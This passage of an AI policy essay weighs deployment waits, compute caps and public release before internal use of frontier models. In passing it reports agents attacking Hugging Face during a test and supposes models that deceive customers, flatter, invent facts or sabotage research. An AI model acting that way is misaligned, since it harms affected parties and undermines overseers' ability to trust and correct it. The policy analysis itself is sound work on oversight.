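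Suppose a developer goes through six more generations of models and waits 60 days each time, or 360 days in total. If research with the older model proceeds at 65% of the speed the new one would allow, the developer loses only 35% of that time, or 126 days. The 65% is invented to match the estimate, but any real figure well above zero would also keep the loss well below 360 days.

Lifland similarly projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. He supports the wait but wants a longer one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström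 (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a cliff.

Amodei rejects a complete stop because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because stopping would delay benefits such as new medicines. These objections are weaker for a shorter wait, but a very short wait also achieves less.

A wait can still be useful if it gives testers enough time. According to the EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Anthropic's 14 days contain ten business days, and a ten-day wait contains only six to eight. Both are longer than the 24 hours that Charnock and colleagues say Anthropic allowed for alignment stress tests before staff began using Claude Mythos Preview widely.

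All these rules permit testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A waiting period therefore protects outsiders only if the tests are properly isolated. The LessWrong proposal adds rules for how developers may handle a model while they wait.

Capping research compute is another way to slow development. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider such a cap about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more lasting benefits.

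### Releasing a model before using it in-house

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, supports Amodei's wait but would add a condition. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. This reverses the usual view of audience, because it requires public access before a model can be used for certain internal work. Patel expects the rule to help developers improve alignment, alert governments and the public to what AI can do, and prevent one company from gaining too much power in secret.

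Patel thus treats a large audience as a safeguard, because more users can find more faults. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. If 500 employees each have 20 conversations a day with the model, they will have 900,000 in 90 days, and the chance that at least one of them encounters the fault is about 59%. In a public service with 100 million conversations a day, the fault would appear about 100 times on the first day. The number of conversations in a popular chatbot makes rare errors more harmful but also easier to discover, provided that users recognise and report them.

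He also thinks that companies will otherwise stop releasing their best models. Releasing a model takes work on filters, customer software and legal questions, which slows research, and voters may turn against models that threaten their jobs. The leading company might expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. Rules that apply only at release would strengthen the incentive to withhold models. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

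Jacob Brinton proposed a simpler rule a week earlier, also on LessWrong, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*. Developers could use only publicly released models for internal research, though he concedes that this would not slow AI enough on its own. Taken literally, the rule would burden some harmless tools. Developers might have to release a small program that removes duplicates from training data, or a deliberately flawed model built for safety research, before using them internally.

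The obvious objection to release is misuse. The employees Mills interviewed fear that their companies' unreleased models are too dangerous for the public. Patel replies that a company with such weak safeguards should be even more afraid to let the model build its successor, which could inherit the same faults and be more capable. He would still allow developers time to add filters before release. If that took 30 days, the total delay would be 120 days. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the principle as taking the lower-stakes risk first.

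This reply is convincing for misalignment, because a company that can't tell whether its model is deceiving customers probably can't tell whether it is sabotaging research either. It is less convincing for misuse, because a model that follows instructions faithfully could be dangerous with a terrorist and fairly safe with a vetted researcher. A larger audience increases the risk from biological weapons, since one malicious user who gets past the filters may be enough to cause the harm, and finding the fault afterwards does not undo it.

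The public might also be testing the wrong model. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for internal research as long as Fable was available to everyone. But Fable has filters that Mythos lacks, and Patel thinks public models could reasonably refuse to do advanced AI research, to keep foreign rivals from benefiting. Fable's users might discover flaws it shares with Mythos, such as flattering people or inventing facts, but they would never see how Mythos behaves with access to a training run. Embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access whom Amodei also wants the law to require, would be better placed to observe that.

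A developer could also comply in name only by charging so much that hardly anyone used the model during the 90 days. To prevent this, the rule would need a minimum number of users. Regulators would then be counting users again, but a developer with too few users would have to keep the model out of its own research for longer, because the model would not have had enough public testing.
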